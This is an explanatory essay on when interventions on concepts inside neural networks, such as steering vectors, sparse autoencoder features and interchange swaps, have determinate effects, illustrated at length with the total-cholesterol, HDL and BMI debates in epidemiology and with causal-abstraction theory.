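# When Interventions on Learned Concepts Are Well Defined

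## What it means to intervene on a concept inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which quantities inside a trained neural network matter to its output, and what computation they take part in. Researchers in the field usually change something inside a network while it runs, observe the effect on the output, and describe the change by naming a concept, as in "we set the carry digit to 1" or "we made the model more formal". The change itself is made to a long list of numbers, and several different changes to that list may fit the same description. The description is harmless shorthand if they all lead to the same output. Otherwise, the question of whether raising formality makes the model less accurate, for example, may have no single answer.

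### Activations and concept variables

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list, called its activations. These can be treated as a vector, h, with one coordinate per neuron. A language model has such a vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. In BERT-base, a small, early language model, the vector has 768 coordinates.

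Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast neural networks with brains, weather and economies because researchers can measure and alter every activation in a network with perfect precision. But the activations are hard to interpret, because individual coordinates often don't match anything a person would name, so analysts define their own variables. A concept variable is a function C that takes an activation vector and returns a value.

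In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a small network in which two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are inputs. Both units are zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when they differ. Let C be 1 if the two units have the same value and 0 otherwise, so that C represents whether the inputs are the same. Neither unit alone represents C. Many states of the two units give C the value 0, including (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0.5).

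For language models, the function is more often linear. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), for example, computes the concept's value as Ah, where A is a matrix with far fewer rows than h has coordinates. If A has a single row, C(h) is one number, such as a formality score. If h has 768 coordinates, the vectors that share a given score fill a 767-dimensional slice, so states with the same score can differ in every other respect.

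### Observing and intervening

Interpretability researchers also study concepts without changing anything in the network, which gives them a different kind of evidence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its example. An analyst can collect prompts, record the activations h, and train a probe (a small classifier that takes activations as its input) to predict whether the model will refuse. If the probe works, then h and refusal are correlated. To intervene, the analyst overwrites h with a chosen vector w, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the refusal rate with the usual one. The standard notation for this is do(h := w), which means setting h to w from outside, regardless of what the earlier layers would have computed.

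A probe can predict refusal from activations that do not cause it. Something in an earlier layer may drive both the refusal and the activations the probe uses, in which case overwriting those activations does not change whether the model refuses. Researchers sometimes overlook this difference between prediction and causation. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the reported method supports. The figure is rough because it depends on how one interprets verbs like "encodes".

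### The concept is made of activations

Activations determine a concept's value but do not cause it. Once the activations h are fixed, C(h) is fixed by definition, with no mechanism in between, just as a team's total score consists of the players' scores and is not an effect of them. Activations do cause what comes later in the network, including the next layer and the output.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, call this relation constitutive and stress that it runs one way. In a population of nerve cells, the exact firing times determine whether the population is in a 30 Hz rhythm, but an instruction to put the population in that rhythm does not determine the firing times. They therefore distinguish two operations. One sets the detailed state to a particular i. The other, do(C = c), sets it to *some* i for which C(i) = c, which leaves a choice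 of i that the concept's name does not determine.

Nobody can therefore change a concept without changing the activations. On the philosopher James Woodward's standard account, an ideal intervention on X may affect the outcome only through X. Taken literally, this rules out every edit to a concept, because every such edit goes through activations and the activations affect the output. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, follows Woodward in amending the rule so that a path through the variable's own components does not violate it. Holding some of the components fixed does not give a cleaner test. If X is the sum of X₁ and X₂, Dong notes, then changing X with X₁ held fixed is simply an intervention on X₂.

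Some philosophers conclude that higher-level properties cause nothing, because lower-level properties already account for every effect. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that this argument holds the wrong things fixed, and that a property can be a cause even though other properties realize it. On that view, it makes sense to ask what a concept inside a network causes, though the answer may depend on how someone sets the concept.

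### Two descriptions of one experiment

Suppose an analyst adds a vector v, multiplied by 4, to a model's activations at layer 16 for every token of the prompt, and the replies become more formal. Anyone with the model and the vector can repeat this from the description "add 4v at layer 16, at every token." We could also describe the same run as "raise the formality score by two points," but a second analyst with only that description and the scoring function could choose from an enormous number of vectors that raise the score by two. The second description specifies a definite experiment only if it makes no difference which of those vectors the analyst chooses.

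Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, worked out the vocabulary for this problem on a medical example, total cholesterol, where different mixtures of two kinds of cholesterol add up to the same level. They call a manipulation ambiguous when the stated value leaves the underlying variables open. They call its effect on an outcome determinate when every way of reaching the value produces the same effect. So an ambiguous manipulation can still have a determinate effect. Carried over to networks, this gives a working definition:

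> Setting C to c has a determinate effect on an outcome Y when every allowed activation state w with C(w) = c gives the same distribution of Y.

In symbols, P(Y | do(h := w)) = P(Y | do(h := w′)) for all allowed states w and w′ with C(w) = C(w′) = c. The definition compares distributions because a language model normally assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and samples one from them.

Epidemiologists have a very similar requirement, which they call consistency. Dong's reservation about it is that two studies can disagree either because the effect is ill-defined or because one of them used an imperfect intervention to measure a well-defined effect. The second explanation is often available in medicine. It is harder to invoke inside a network, where the analyst can set any activation exactly, although an edit can still change more than the analyst intended. Dong also requires only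 a *sufficiently* definite effect. That seems right for large networks, where two different edits will almost never give exactly the same probabilities, but the analyst then has to say how much difference is tolerable.

### Three ways to make the edit

A *steering vector* is a direction v that the analyst adds to the activations, turning h into h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers commonly obtain v from contrasting prompts, for example by subtracting the average activations on casual text from those on formal text. The method defines the edit and names its result, but it does not by itself include a function C that determines which other edits count as the same change in formality.

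A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations in a different set of coordinates. An encoder φ turns the activation vector h into a list of numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder ψ rebuilds h from that list. Training minimizes

‖h − ψ(φ(h))‖² + λ‖φ(h)‖₁

where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most entries at or near zero. Each entry is a feature. Analysts name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, and they intervene by changing its value and adding the corresponding change back into the activations.

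In an *interchange intervention*, the analyst runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then runs the base again with part of its activations replaced by the source's. This doesn't require a named direction. In a multiple-choice example that Muratore and Mathis describe, the base prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks for their color, and offers four colors labeled X, C, P and A, with brown second. In the source prompt, the correct option is fourth and labeled D. If the replaced part of the activations represents the position of the correct option, the model should now answer A, the fourth label in the base prompt, rather than D.

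Replacing the whole vector would be a crude test, since a single activation vector holds many variables at once. Analysts therefore usually replace only a subspace, that is, the part of the vector that lies along a few chosen directions. Write b and s for the base and source activations, and let the rows of A be those directions, at right angles to one another and of length one. With π = AᵀA, the projection onto the subspace, the new activations are

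h′ = πs + (I − π)b

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the source's part inside the subspace, and the second is everything in the base outside it.

To score such swaps, the analyst writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of tested base–source pairs on which they agree. As Muratore and Mathis point out, the calculation uses only the algorithm's final output. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a method for locating variables in networks, distinguishes between a set of instructions for what to swap and a map from activation states to concept values, both of which the definition above requires.

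### A swap in two dimensions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer to "p and q" on all four inputs. The obvious algorithm keeps p and q as separate variables and then combines them, but the network may or may not work this way.

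Let the base be p = 0, q = 1, with activations (−0.34, 0.94), and let the source be p = 1, q = 1, with activations (0.60, 1.28). In the algorithm, giving the base the source's value of p makes both variables true, so the output should become "true". Copying the first neuron's activation from the source to the base gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

We can instead swap along A = (0.94, 0.34), the direction the activations move when p goes from 0 to 1. The source's component along A is (0.94, 0.34). The base, (−0.34, 0.94), has no component along A, so all of it stays. Adding the two gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". Across all sixteen pairings of a base with a source, swaps along A always match the algorithm's output. Swaps of the first neuron match it fifteen times, an accuracy of 94%, and fail only on the pair above.

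In this network, the right direction follows from the weights. For larger networks, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the directions by gradient descent so that the swaps reproduce the algorithm's outputs as often as possible.

### Four choices the analyst makes

Whether an effect is determinate depends on the function C, the allowed edits, the outcome and the inputs. The two-neuron network is enough to show all four dependencies.

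Suppose an analyst defines C as 1 whenever the first neuron is above 0.5. C always correctly shows whether p is true, because the neuron is at 0.60 or 0.94 when p is true and at 0 or −0.34 when it is false. But take the base p = 0, q = 1 again and set C to 1 by writing a new value into that neuron. Writing 0.60 yields "false", as before, while writing 0.94 brings the sum to 1.88 and yields "true". Both values set C to 1, but they give opposite answers. If C is instead the coordinate along A, every source with p = 1 supplies the same value, and swapping it in always gives "true" on this base. Woodward makes the general point in a paper on variable choice that many methods of causal inference lead to different conclusions about the same system depending on which variables the researcher uses.

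Even with the better variable, the analyst has to restrict which edits are allowed. The swap along A left the rest of the base's activations in place. If the analyst instead allows any state whose coordinate along A is 1, then both (0.60, 1.28) and (0.94, 0.34) are allowed, and the second has a sum of only 1.28, so the network outputs "false". Joshi and colleagues call the set of permitted manipulations the intervention class, and they want researchers to state it with every interpretability claim.

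Whether an intervention is well defined depends on the outcome being measured, because two ways of carrying it out can differ in their effect on one outcome but not on another. For the first-neuron variable with base p = 0, q = 0, writing either 0.60 or 0.94 into the neuron gives the answer "false", so the effect on the answer is determinate. The effect on the sum is not, since the sum is 0.60 in one case and 0.94 in the other. Dong therefore insists that one should never call an intervention well defined without saying for which effect.

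The two values of the first neuron lead to the same answer on three of the four possible base inputs and differ only on p = 0, q = 1. An analyst who didn't test that input would have concluded that the effect was determinate. With four inputs, the analyst can test them all, but a language model accepts far too many prompts for that. A finding that an effect is determinate in a language model therefore holds, strictly, only for the prompts tested.

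## Total cholesterol: one level with two different effects

Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle, and total cholesterol is the amount in all of them combined. In the textbook account, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) contributes to the deposits that clog arteries, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) helps to clear them. Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who know only about total cholesterol, find that it is associated with heart disease, and recommend diets that lower it. Different diets change HDL and LDL in different proportions, so experiments on them give very different results.

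### The numbers

In the example, HDL and LDL can each be low or high. A person has high HDL with probability 0.2 and, independently, high LDL with probability 0.4. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are high. Spirtes and Scheines also invent Disease 1, which depends only on HDL, and Disease 2, which depends only on LDL.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Risk of heart disease | Risk of Disease 1 |
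|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Suppose a doctor sets someone's total cholesterol to medium. The risk of heart disease becomes 0.1 if the doctor does this with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. The rate in the whole population is 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium can either cut the risk to about a fifth of the population rate or raise it to two thirds above that rate.

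Observational data don't settle which of these to expect. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the rate of heart disease is

(0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.268 / 0.44 ≈ 0.61

The risk of 0.61 is an average over people with medium cholesterol, of whom 27% have high HDL and 73% have high LDL. It is the right figure for an insurer who knows only that a customer's cholesterol is medium. It doesn't predict what will happen if someone changes a patient's cholesterol, because neither way of doing so produces a risk of 0.61.

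To remove the ambiguity, the researchers have to replace total cholesterol with HDL and LDL. Dong points out that the ambiguity would remain even in a study with no random error and no confounding (a third factor influencing both the supposed cause and the outcome). Adjusting for other variables in the usual way would not remove it either.

### Why a randomized trial hides the problem

Randomized trials don't solve this problem, though they are the standard protection against misleading correlations. Suppose a trial randomly assigns people to low or medium total cholesterol, and the low group has a heart disease rate of 0.4. To bring the other group to medium, the investigators must choose a particular drug or diet. If their drug raises HDL, the rate in that group is 0.1, and they conclude that medium cholesterol protects the heart. A second team uses a drug that raises LDL, finds a rate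 of 0.8, and concludes the opposite. Each team would get the same result every time it repeated its own trial, and neither could tell from its own data that the result depends on the drug.

A treatment could also raise HDL in some patients and LDL in others. If a fraction s of the patients reach medium cholesterol through HDL, the group's risk is

0.1s + 0.8(1 − s) = 0.8 − 0.7s

The trial reproduces the observational figure of 0.61 only if s is 0.27, the existing proportion in the population. If s is 4/7, or about 0.57, the risk is 0.4, the same as in the low group, and the investigators would conclude that total cholesterol has no effect on heart disease.

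### Four possible answers

Spirtes and Scheines consider four replies to the question of what happens to heart disease when someone sets total cholesterol to medium. Without further information, the most informative reply is the whole range, that the risk becomes either 0.1 or 0.8. A Bayesian might instead assign a probability to each way of reaching medium and take the average. Equal probabilities give 0.45, while the population's own proportions give 0.61 again. The accuracy of that average depends on the guess about which method people will use. A more cautious researcher could say "can't tell".

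The remaining option is to report one possible value, such as 0.1, without mentioning the others. A randomized trial produces this answer, which Spirtes and Scheines call misleading.

But to give the range, a researcher has to know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines think it quite plausible that someone manipulating total cholesterol would not know this and would have no reason to suspect that the manipulation was ambiguous.

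Someone who does know can remove the ambiguity by completing the instruction. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) shows how to write such instructions formally. Its version of the example adds a third component, very low-density lipoprotein (VLDL), so the total is HDL + LDL + VLDL. Suppose a patient's levels are 50, 120 and 30, for a total of 200. "Set the total to 220" allows any three levels that add up to 220. "Set the total to 220 and leave HDL and VLDL at the levels determined by the patient's diet" has one solution, an LDL level of 140.

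### When the ambiguity does no harm

Spirtes and Scheines then change only the risks of heart disease. The risk is now 0.1 if both kinds of cholesterol are low, 0.3 if either one is high, and 0.8 if both are high. Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a risk of 0.3 whichever way the doctor does it, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. The observed rate among people with medium cholesterol is also 0.3, so observation does predict the result of intervening.

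The effect on Disease 1 is still not determinate. The disease has a probability of 0.9 if the doctor raises HDL and 0.2 if the doctor raises LDL.

With the new numbers, high HDL raises the risk of heart disease from 0.1 to 0.3 in people with low LDL, so the example no longer matches textbook medicine. Total cholesterol works as a variable here because its two components have the same effect on the risk.

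### The faithfulness assumption

Determinate effects pose a problem for causal faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference. Researchers who infer causes from observational data often draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrows guarantee that certain variables are independent of one another, whatever the exact probabilities. Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no other independences. Researchers usually justify it by arguing that any other independence would require an exact coincidence between probabilities, and that such coincidences are vanishingly rare.

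When the risks are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, a person's HDL and LDL give no further information about heart disease once we know their total cholesterol. This holds only because the two middle risks are exactly equal. If one were 0.31, it would fail, even though the arrows from HDL and LDL to heart disease would be the same. Faithfulness rules out such coincidences, so a researcher who assumes it has already assumed that total cholesterol has no determinate effect on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines modify the principle to allow them.

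The modification seems reasonable. A sum is worth computing mainly when its parts have similar effects, so equal effects are less of a coincidence than the standard justification implies.

### What researchers can infer from observation

Suppose researchers have unlimited observational data on total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and Disease 2, but have never measured HDL or LDL. Spirtes and Scheines list what these researchers could safely conclude about the effect of setting each variable on each of the others. In the table below, "opposing" means the original risks, where HDL protects against heart disease, and "matching" means the revised risks, where HDL and LDL have the same effect on it. "Strict" means the researchers assume no manipulation is ambiguous, and "relaxed" means they allow that some may be.

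| Variable set | Effect on | Opposing, strict | Opposing, relaxed | Matching, strict | Matching, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 or 2 | the other disease | none | none | none | none |
| Disease 1 or 2 | heart disease, total cholesterol | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell |
| Total cholesterol | Disease 1, Disease 2 | none | can't tell | none | can't tell |
| Total cholesterol | heart disease | can't tell | can't tell | observed rate | observed rate |
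| Heart disease | Disease 1, Disease 2 | none | can't tell | none | none |
| Heart disease | total cholesterol | can't tell | can't tell | none | none |

The strict assumption leads to a false conclusion about total cholesterol and Disease 1. Both invented diseases are correlated with total cholesterol but independent of each other. If total cholesterol caused either disease, the two diseases would be correlated, so by the standard reasoning it causes neither. Yet a doctor who moves a patient from low to medium cholesterol by raising HDL also raises the risk of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. This reasoning fails because nobody can set total cholesterol without setting HDL or LDL.

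Allowing for ambiguity avoids this mistake but leaves fewer conclusions. With opposing effects, the number of definite answers falls from six to two, out of twelve pairs of variables. With matching effects, it falls only from eight to six, and the researchers can still conclude that setting total cholesterol to a given level produces the heart disease rate they observed at that level.

Researchers can tell whether HDL and LDL have opposing or matching effects without measuring either, because Disease 1 provides a clue about HDL. Among people with medium cholesterol, opposing effects give a heart disease rate of about 36% for those with Disease 1 and 77% for those without it. Matching effects give a rate of 30% in both groups. A gap between the groups suggests that total cholesterol leaves out something that matters, though it could also mean that Disease 1 itself protects the heart.

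Spirtes and Scheines do not offer a general method. If the two invented diseases are independent only after researchers account for another measured variable, no simple reinterpretation of the standard results is both reliable and informative. In the cases of this kind that they tried, they could at least tell from the data that the standard method was unsafe.

### The real diet trials

Total cholesterol was central to early research on diet and heart disease. In 1961 the American Heart Association advised people who had had heart attacks to eat less saturated fat, on the theory that saturated fat raises total cholesterol. According to *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, no randomized trial had yet tested the link between types of fat and coronary risk in such patients.

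According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017), some later diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found that it increased it. The paper attributes this conflict to treating total cholesterol as a single cause. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) makes the weaker claim that ambiguity about how people manipulated total cholesterol partly explains the historical debate.

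In the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, which ran from 1968 to 1973, investigators replaced saturated fat with corn oil in the diets of about half of 9,423 people in nursing homes and mental hospitals. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* reports that total cholesterol fell by 31.2 mg/dL in the corn oil group and 5.0 mg/dL in the control group. The corn oil group nevertheless had slightly more heart attacks and sudden deaths, 27.2 per 1,000 person-years compared with 25.7 in the control group. The cholesterol figures are totals, so they don't show whether a change in the balance of HDL and LDL was responsible.

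*The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis* stresses other candidates, namely trans fats and linoleic acid (a fatty acid that makes up about half of corn oil). The paper argues for one side of a long dispute, but a diet could certainly harm people in ways that don't involve cholesterol.

The smaller Sydney trial leaves the same question open. It enrolled 458 men who had recently had coronary events, and gave one group safflower oil in place of saturated fat. *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health* reports that 17.6% of that group died, compared with 11.8% of the controls, and warns that the study had many weaknesses.

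### Does HDL protect the heart?

The gap between 0.1 and 0.8 in the example depends on the assumption that HDL protects the heart. Observational studies show fewer heart attacks among people with more HDL cholesterol, but attempts to confirm that HDL prevents them have mostly failed.

Some evidence comes from Mendelian randomization, a method that relies on people inheriting gene variants more or less at random. A variant that raises HDL therefore resembles a randomized trial that lasts a lifetime. The review *CANHEART* describes two such analyses by Voight and colleagues. In one, carriers of a variant in *LIPG*, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL, had HDL levels that predicted 13% lower odds of a heart attack. The actual odds ratio was 0.99, essentially no difference.

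According to *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox*, the other analysis combined 14 common variants. A rise in HDL of one standard deviation was associated with an odds ratio of 0.93 (uncertainty range 0.68 to 1.26), compared with the 0.62 suggested by observational studies. For LDL, by contrast, both genetic and observational evidence indicated that higher levels are harmful.

Mutations that lower HDL provide further evidence that changing HDL may not change the risk of heart disease. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes Danish carriers of mutations in the gene *ABCA1*, whose HDL was 17 mg/dL below normal throughout their lives. In one of the groups studied, HDL lower by that amount was associated with a 70% higher rate of heart disease. The carriers had no detectable increase (odds ratio 0.93), although the estimate was imprecise. *CANHEART* reports that niacin and a class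 of drugs called CETP inhibitors raised HDL but consistently failed to improve outcomes in large trials.

Later genetic evidence suggests that the question "does HDL protect?" may be ambiguous. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* (Thomas, Wei and Tall, 2021) re-examined the *LIPG* variant with about six times as many patients. This time the variant did look protective, with an odds ratio for coronary disease of 0.64 per standard deviation of HDL. Variants in two other genes, *LCAT* and *LIPC*, also raise HDL, but their odds ratio was 1.28, meaning more disease.

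Thomas and colleagues propose that HDL cholesterol stands in for how well HDL particles remove cholesterol from cells in the artery wall, which nobody measured. The *LIPG* variant may improve this removal, while the others only add more cholesterol to each particle. A commentary on their study, *Genetic evidence for independent causal relationships*, finds the idea consistent with what is known about HDL but says it still needs direct experimental support.

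The type of particle may matter too. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* describes a genetic study that linked more cholesterol in large HDL particles to higher risk, and more cholesterol in medium-sized ones to lower risk. HDL cholesterol would then have the same defect as total cholesterol. Thomas and colleagues got an odds ratio of 0.87 for HDL when they pooled all their variants, but they describe their pooled results as a composite of hundreds of different mechanisms. Like the 0.61 in the example, such a figure need not match the effect of any particular way of raising HDL. LDL variants had much more uniform effects.

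Genetic evidence doesn't always predict what a drug will do, either. It had long suggested that lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, causes heart disease. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% on average in a trial of 8,323 patients. Yet *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the drug did not significantly reduce the trial's combined measure of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent procedures. One possible reason is that having a low level from birth and lowering it after someone is already ill are different interventions, even if the blood test gives the same reading.

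The textbook example simplifies considerably. HDL's protective effect is doubtful as a general rule, real cholesterol levels are continuous, and the total includes more than two components. HDL and LDL are also hard to change in isolation. Thomas and colleagues found that 47% of the variants that affect HDL also affect triglycerides, another kind of fat in the blood. The example still works because it needs only a total whose components affect the outcome differently.

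### The dispute over body mass index

Epidemiologists have argued for years over a similar problem with body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality don't address a meaningful causal question. Such studies don't record how each person reached a BMI of, say, 20, and different ways of reaching it could lead to different risks of death, even in the same person. They call the outcome under an assigned BMI of 20 "too vague a concept" (quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*). If the goal is to inform policy, they recommend studying behaviors that people can change, such as diet and exercise.

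*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this rule would disqualify many other accepted causes, including high blood pressure and the inherited BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, and that epidemiologists would then study only interventions, not the causes of disease. Defenders of the rule answer that an intervention must be well defined but doesn't have to be something humans can carry out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) respond in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al., Chiolero, and Schooling et al* that nobody has made clear what "well defined" means.

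The computer scientist Judea Pearl rejects the rule altogether. On the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), Pearl compares it to denying that stars move because telescopes are imperfect. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) argues that diet and exercise are imperfect instruments for studying obesity because they have side effects, but that the effect of obesity doesn't depend on the instruments. Pearl uses do(obesity = x) to mean a hypothetical, minimal change that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the way the body responds to fat. As an example, Pearl imagines Nature increasing the fat content of one muscle by 1% and letting the rest of the body react.

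Pearl also argues that such effects are useful even if nobody can produce the minimal change. Researchers who vary cigarette advertising still want to know what smoking does to the lungs, because that effect carries over between countries, while people's response to advertising may not. If smoking did not affect cancer, we would know that higher cigarette taxes could not reduce cancer rates by reducing smoking. If an effect is ill-defined whenever it depends on how the cause is changed, then blood pressure has no well-defined effect on any organ, although doctors measure it all the time.

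This is a strong reply to the complaint about side effects, but it doesn't solve the problem with total cholesterol. If HDL and LDL are both low, a minimal change that brings total cholesterol to medium could raise either one, and requiring the change to be minimal doesn't determine which. Pearl himself grants that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which a list of many factors would describe better. He also says that partly specified actions, such as painting a wall "red or blue", produce a range of values unless one adds further assumptions. "Set BMI to 20" is an action of that kind if bodies with the same BMI differ in ways that affect mortality. Pearl's defense therefore works for the detailed list of factors, but it works for BMI only if there are no such differences.

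### Dong's two conditions

Dong's proposal separates the questions that this dispute runs together. An intervention on X is well defined for studying its effect on Y if it meets two conditions:

1. X has a sufficiently determinate effect on Y under ideal interventions, which need only be conceivable.
2. Researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have, either directly or by some indirect method.

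Total cholesterol fails the first condition, so a better trial would not help. Dong calls such a variable heterogeneous. The usual remedy is to split it into its components. But a coarse variable may be worth keeping if its components have similar effects, because coarse variables are easier to measure and apply more widely.

Exercise fails the second condition as a way of studying obesity because it improves health by routes other than weight loss. Dong calls this a ham-handed intervention. Researchers may be able to correct for the other routes. Suppose an exercise program lowers the risk of death by five percentage points overall, but by only two points in people whose weight doesn't change. If the effects of weight loss and the other routes simply add, weight loss accounts for the remaining three points. Dong objects that Hernán and Taubman show that methods of changing obesity have side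 effects, but not that obesity itself lacks a determinate effect. Whether obesity has one depends on how fat tissue causes disease, which physiologists are still studying.

Comparing several methods can help answer it. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes an earlier suggestion by Yanovski and colleagues to randomly assign people to treatments that cause weight loss through different mechanisms. If their health improves by similar amounts, weight loss itself is probably responsible. If the improvements differ, the comparison alone cannot show whether the treatments had different side effects or the weight loss itself was of different kinds.

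Which of these explanations applies depends on how the researcher defines the variable. BMI includes both muscle and fat. If exercise replaces some fat with muscle, the new muscle is part of how that person reaches a given BMI, so any benefit from it makes BMI heterogeneous. If the variable is body fat, the muscle is not part of it, and its benefit is a side effect. Similarly, when an analyst edits a neural network's activations, the analyst's function C determines which changes belong to the concept and which are extra.

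People may also disagree about what a variable consists of. Dong's example is race, which some scholars treat as biological, others as social, and others as partly a matter of ancestry. An ideal intervention on race would change different things under each view, and Dong thinks Pearl is too quick to treat race like obesity. Imagining a society in which two groups differ only in race would make the intervention precise, but Dong worries that "race" in that society may no longer be what people wanted to study.

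## Grouped and averaged variables: why the method of intervention must be stated

A simplified causal model should predict the same effects of an intervention as a detailed model of the same system. A model that uses total cholesterol as a variable fails this requirement, which Rubenstein and colleagues defined precisely. Several later papers discuss what to do when a model fails it, and they mostly recommend that the modeler state how the intervention will be carried out. The effect is then definite, but only for the stated method.

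### Intervening before or after summarizing

Let τ be the function that turns low-level values into high-level ones, for example by adding HDL and LDL. Let i be an intervention on the low-level variables. We can predict its high-level result by carrying out i in the detailed model and then applying τ to whatever happens. Or we can first translate i into its high-level description, ω(i), and carry that out in the simple model. Rubenstein and colleagues require both routes to give the same distribution, for every intervention i that the modeler allows:

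τ(P_low under do(i)) = P_high under do(ω(i))

If this holds, they call the simple model an exact transformation of the detailed one. They argue that a statement like "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only in that case. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call a general version of this equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction". They derive several competing definitions from it and note that researchers have not agreed on which one suits which situation.

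Raising HDL and raising LDL in the detailed model can both translate to "set total cholesterol to medium" in the simple model. The simple model then gives one risk of heart disease where the detailed model gives two, and no choice of numbers in the simple model can fix this.

The translation must also preserve how interventions combine. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the simple model contains only their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second step leaves the first in place in the detailed model, but in the simple model the steps become "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", which contradict each other, so anyone using that model would think they had to undo the first step. Rubenstein and colleagues rule out such translations even when all the distributions match.

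### When an average works

Some averages meet the requirement. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a group of causes, W, and a group of effects, Z, where each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. They prove that the average of the causes can replace the group if every cause has the same total effect on the Z variables.

Suppose one unit of W₁ adds 3 to Z₁ and 1 to Z₂, while one unit of W₂ adds 2 to each, so a unit of either adds 4 in total. Raising the average of W₁ and W₂ by 1 takes two units, which can be split between them in any way. The average of Z₁ and Z₂ rises by 4 however the units are split. But the effect on Z₁ alone depends on the split, since Z₁ rises by 6 if both units go to W₁ and by 4 if both go to W₂.

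The proof assumes that an experimenter sets all the W variables, all the Z variables, or both. If the experimenter set only Z₁, Z₂ would still respond to its causes, so the average of the two would depend partly on the intervention and partly on those causes. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that all their examples would fail if they allowed a larger set of interventions.

*Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) proves a similar result for one series of measurements that drives another. It summarizes each series by a weighted sum over time. If the two sets of weights match in a particular way, the first series affects the second series' weighted sum only through its own weighted sum, so an experimenter need not specify what happens at each time step. More generally, Beckers and Halpern say informally in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) that grouping variables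 makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions.

### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, discuss the corresponding rule for merging values, called the abstract invariance condition. If two low-level states v₁ and v₂ have the same high-level value, so that τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then every mechanism in the detailed model must produce the same high-level result from both when all the background factors outside the model are held fixed. A vote count usually meets this condition, because if 60 out of 100 people vote for a law, it makes no difference which 60 they are.

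The condition is stricter than requiring a determinate effect, because it must hold in each case. Two insurance plans could each approve half of all claims, with one approving exactly the claims that the other rejects. The approval rate would be 0.5 under either plan, so the effect on the approval rate is determinate. But merging the plans violates the condition, because the outcome of any particular claim depends on the plan. This matters for questions about individual cases, such as whether a rejected claim would have succeeded under the other plan.

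Xia and Bareinboim think researchers often violate the condition without noticing. Reducing the number of variables discards information by definition, and the condition fails whenever that information affects something downstream. Researchers can rarely check whether it does, because they rarely know the true mechanisms. Lorenz and Tull point out that neural networks are an exception, since the detailed model is fully known.

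### Two cheap insurance plans

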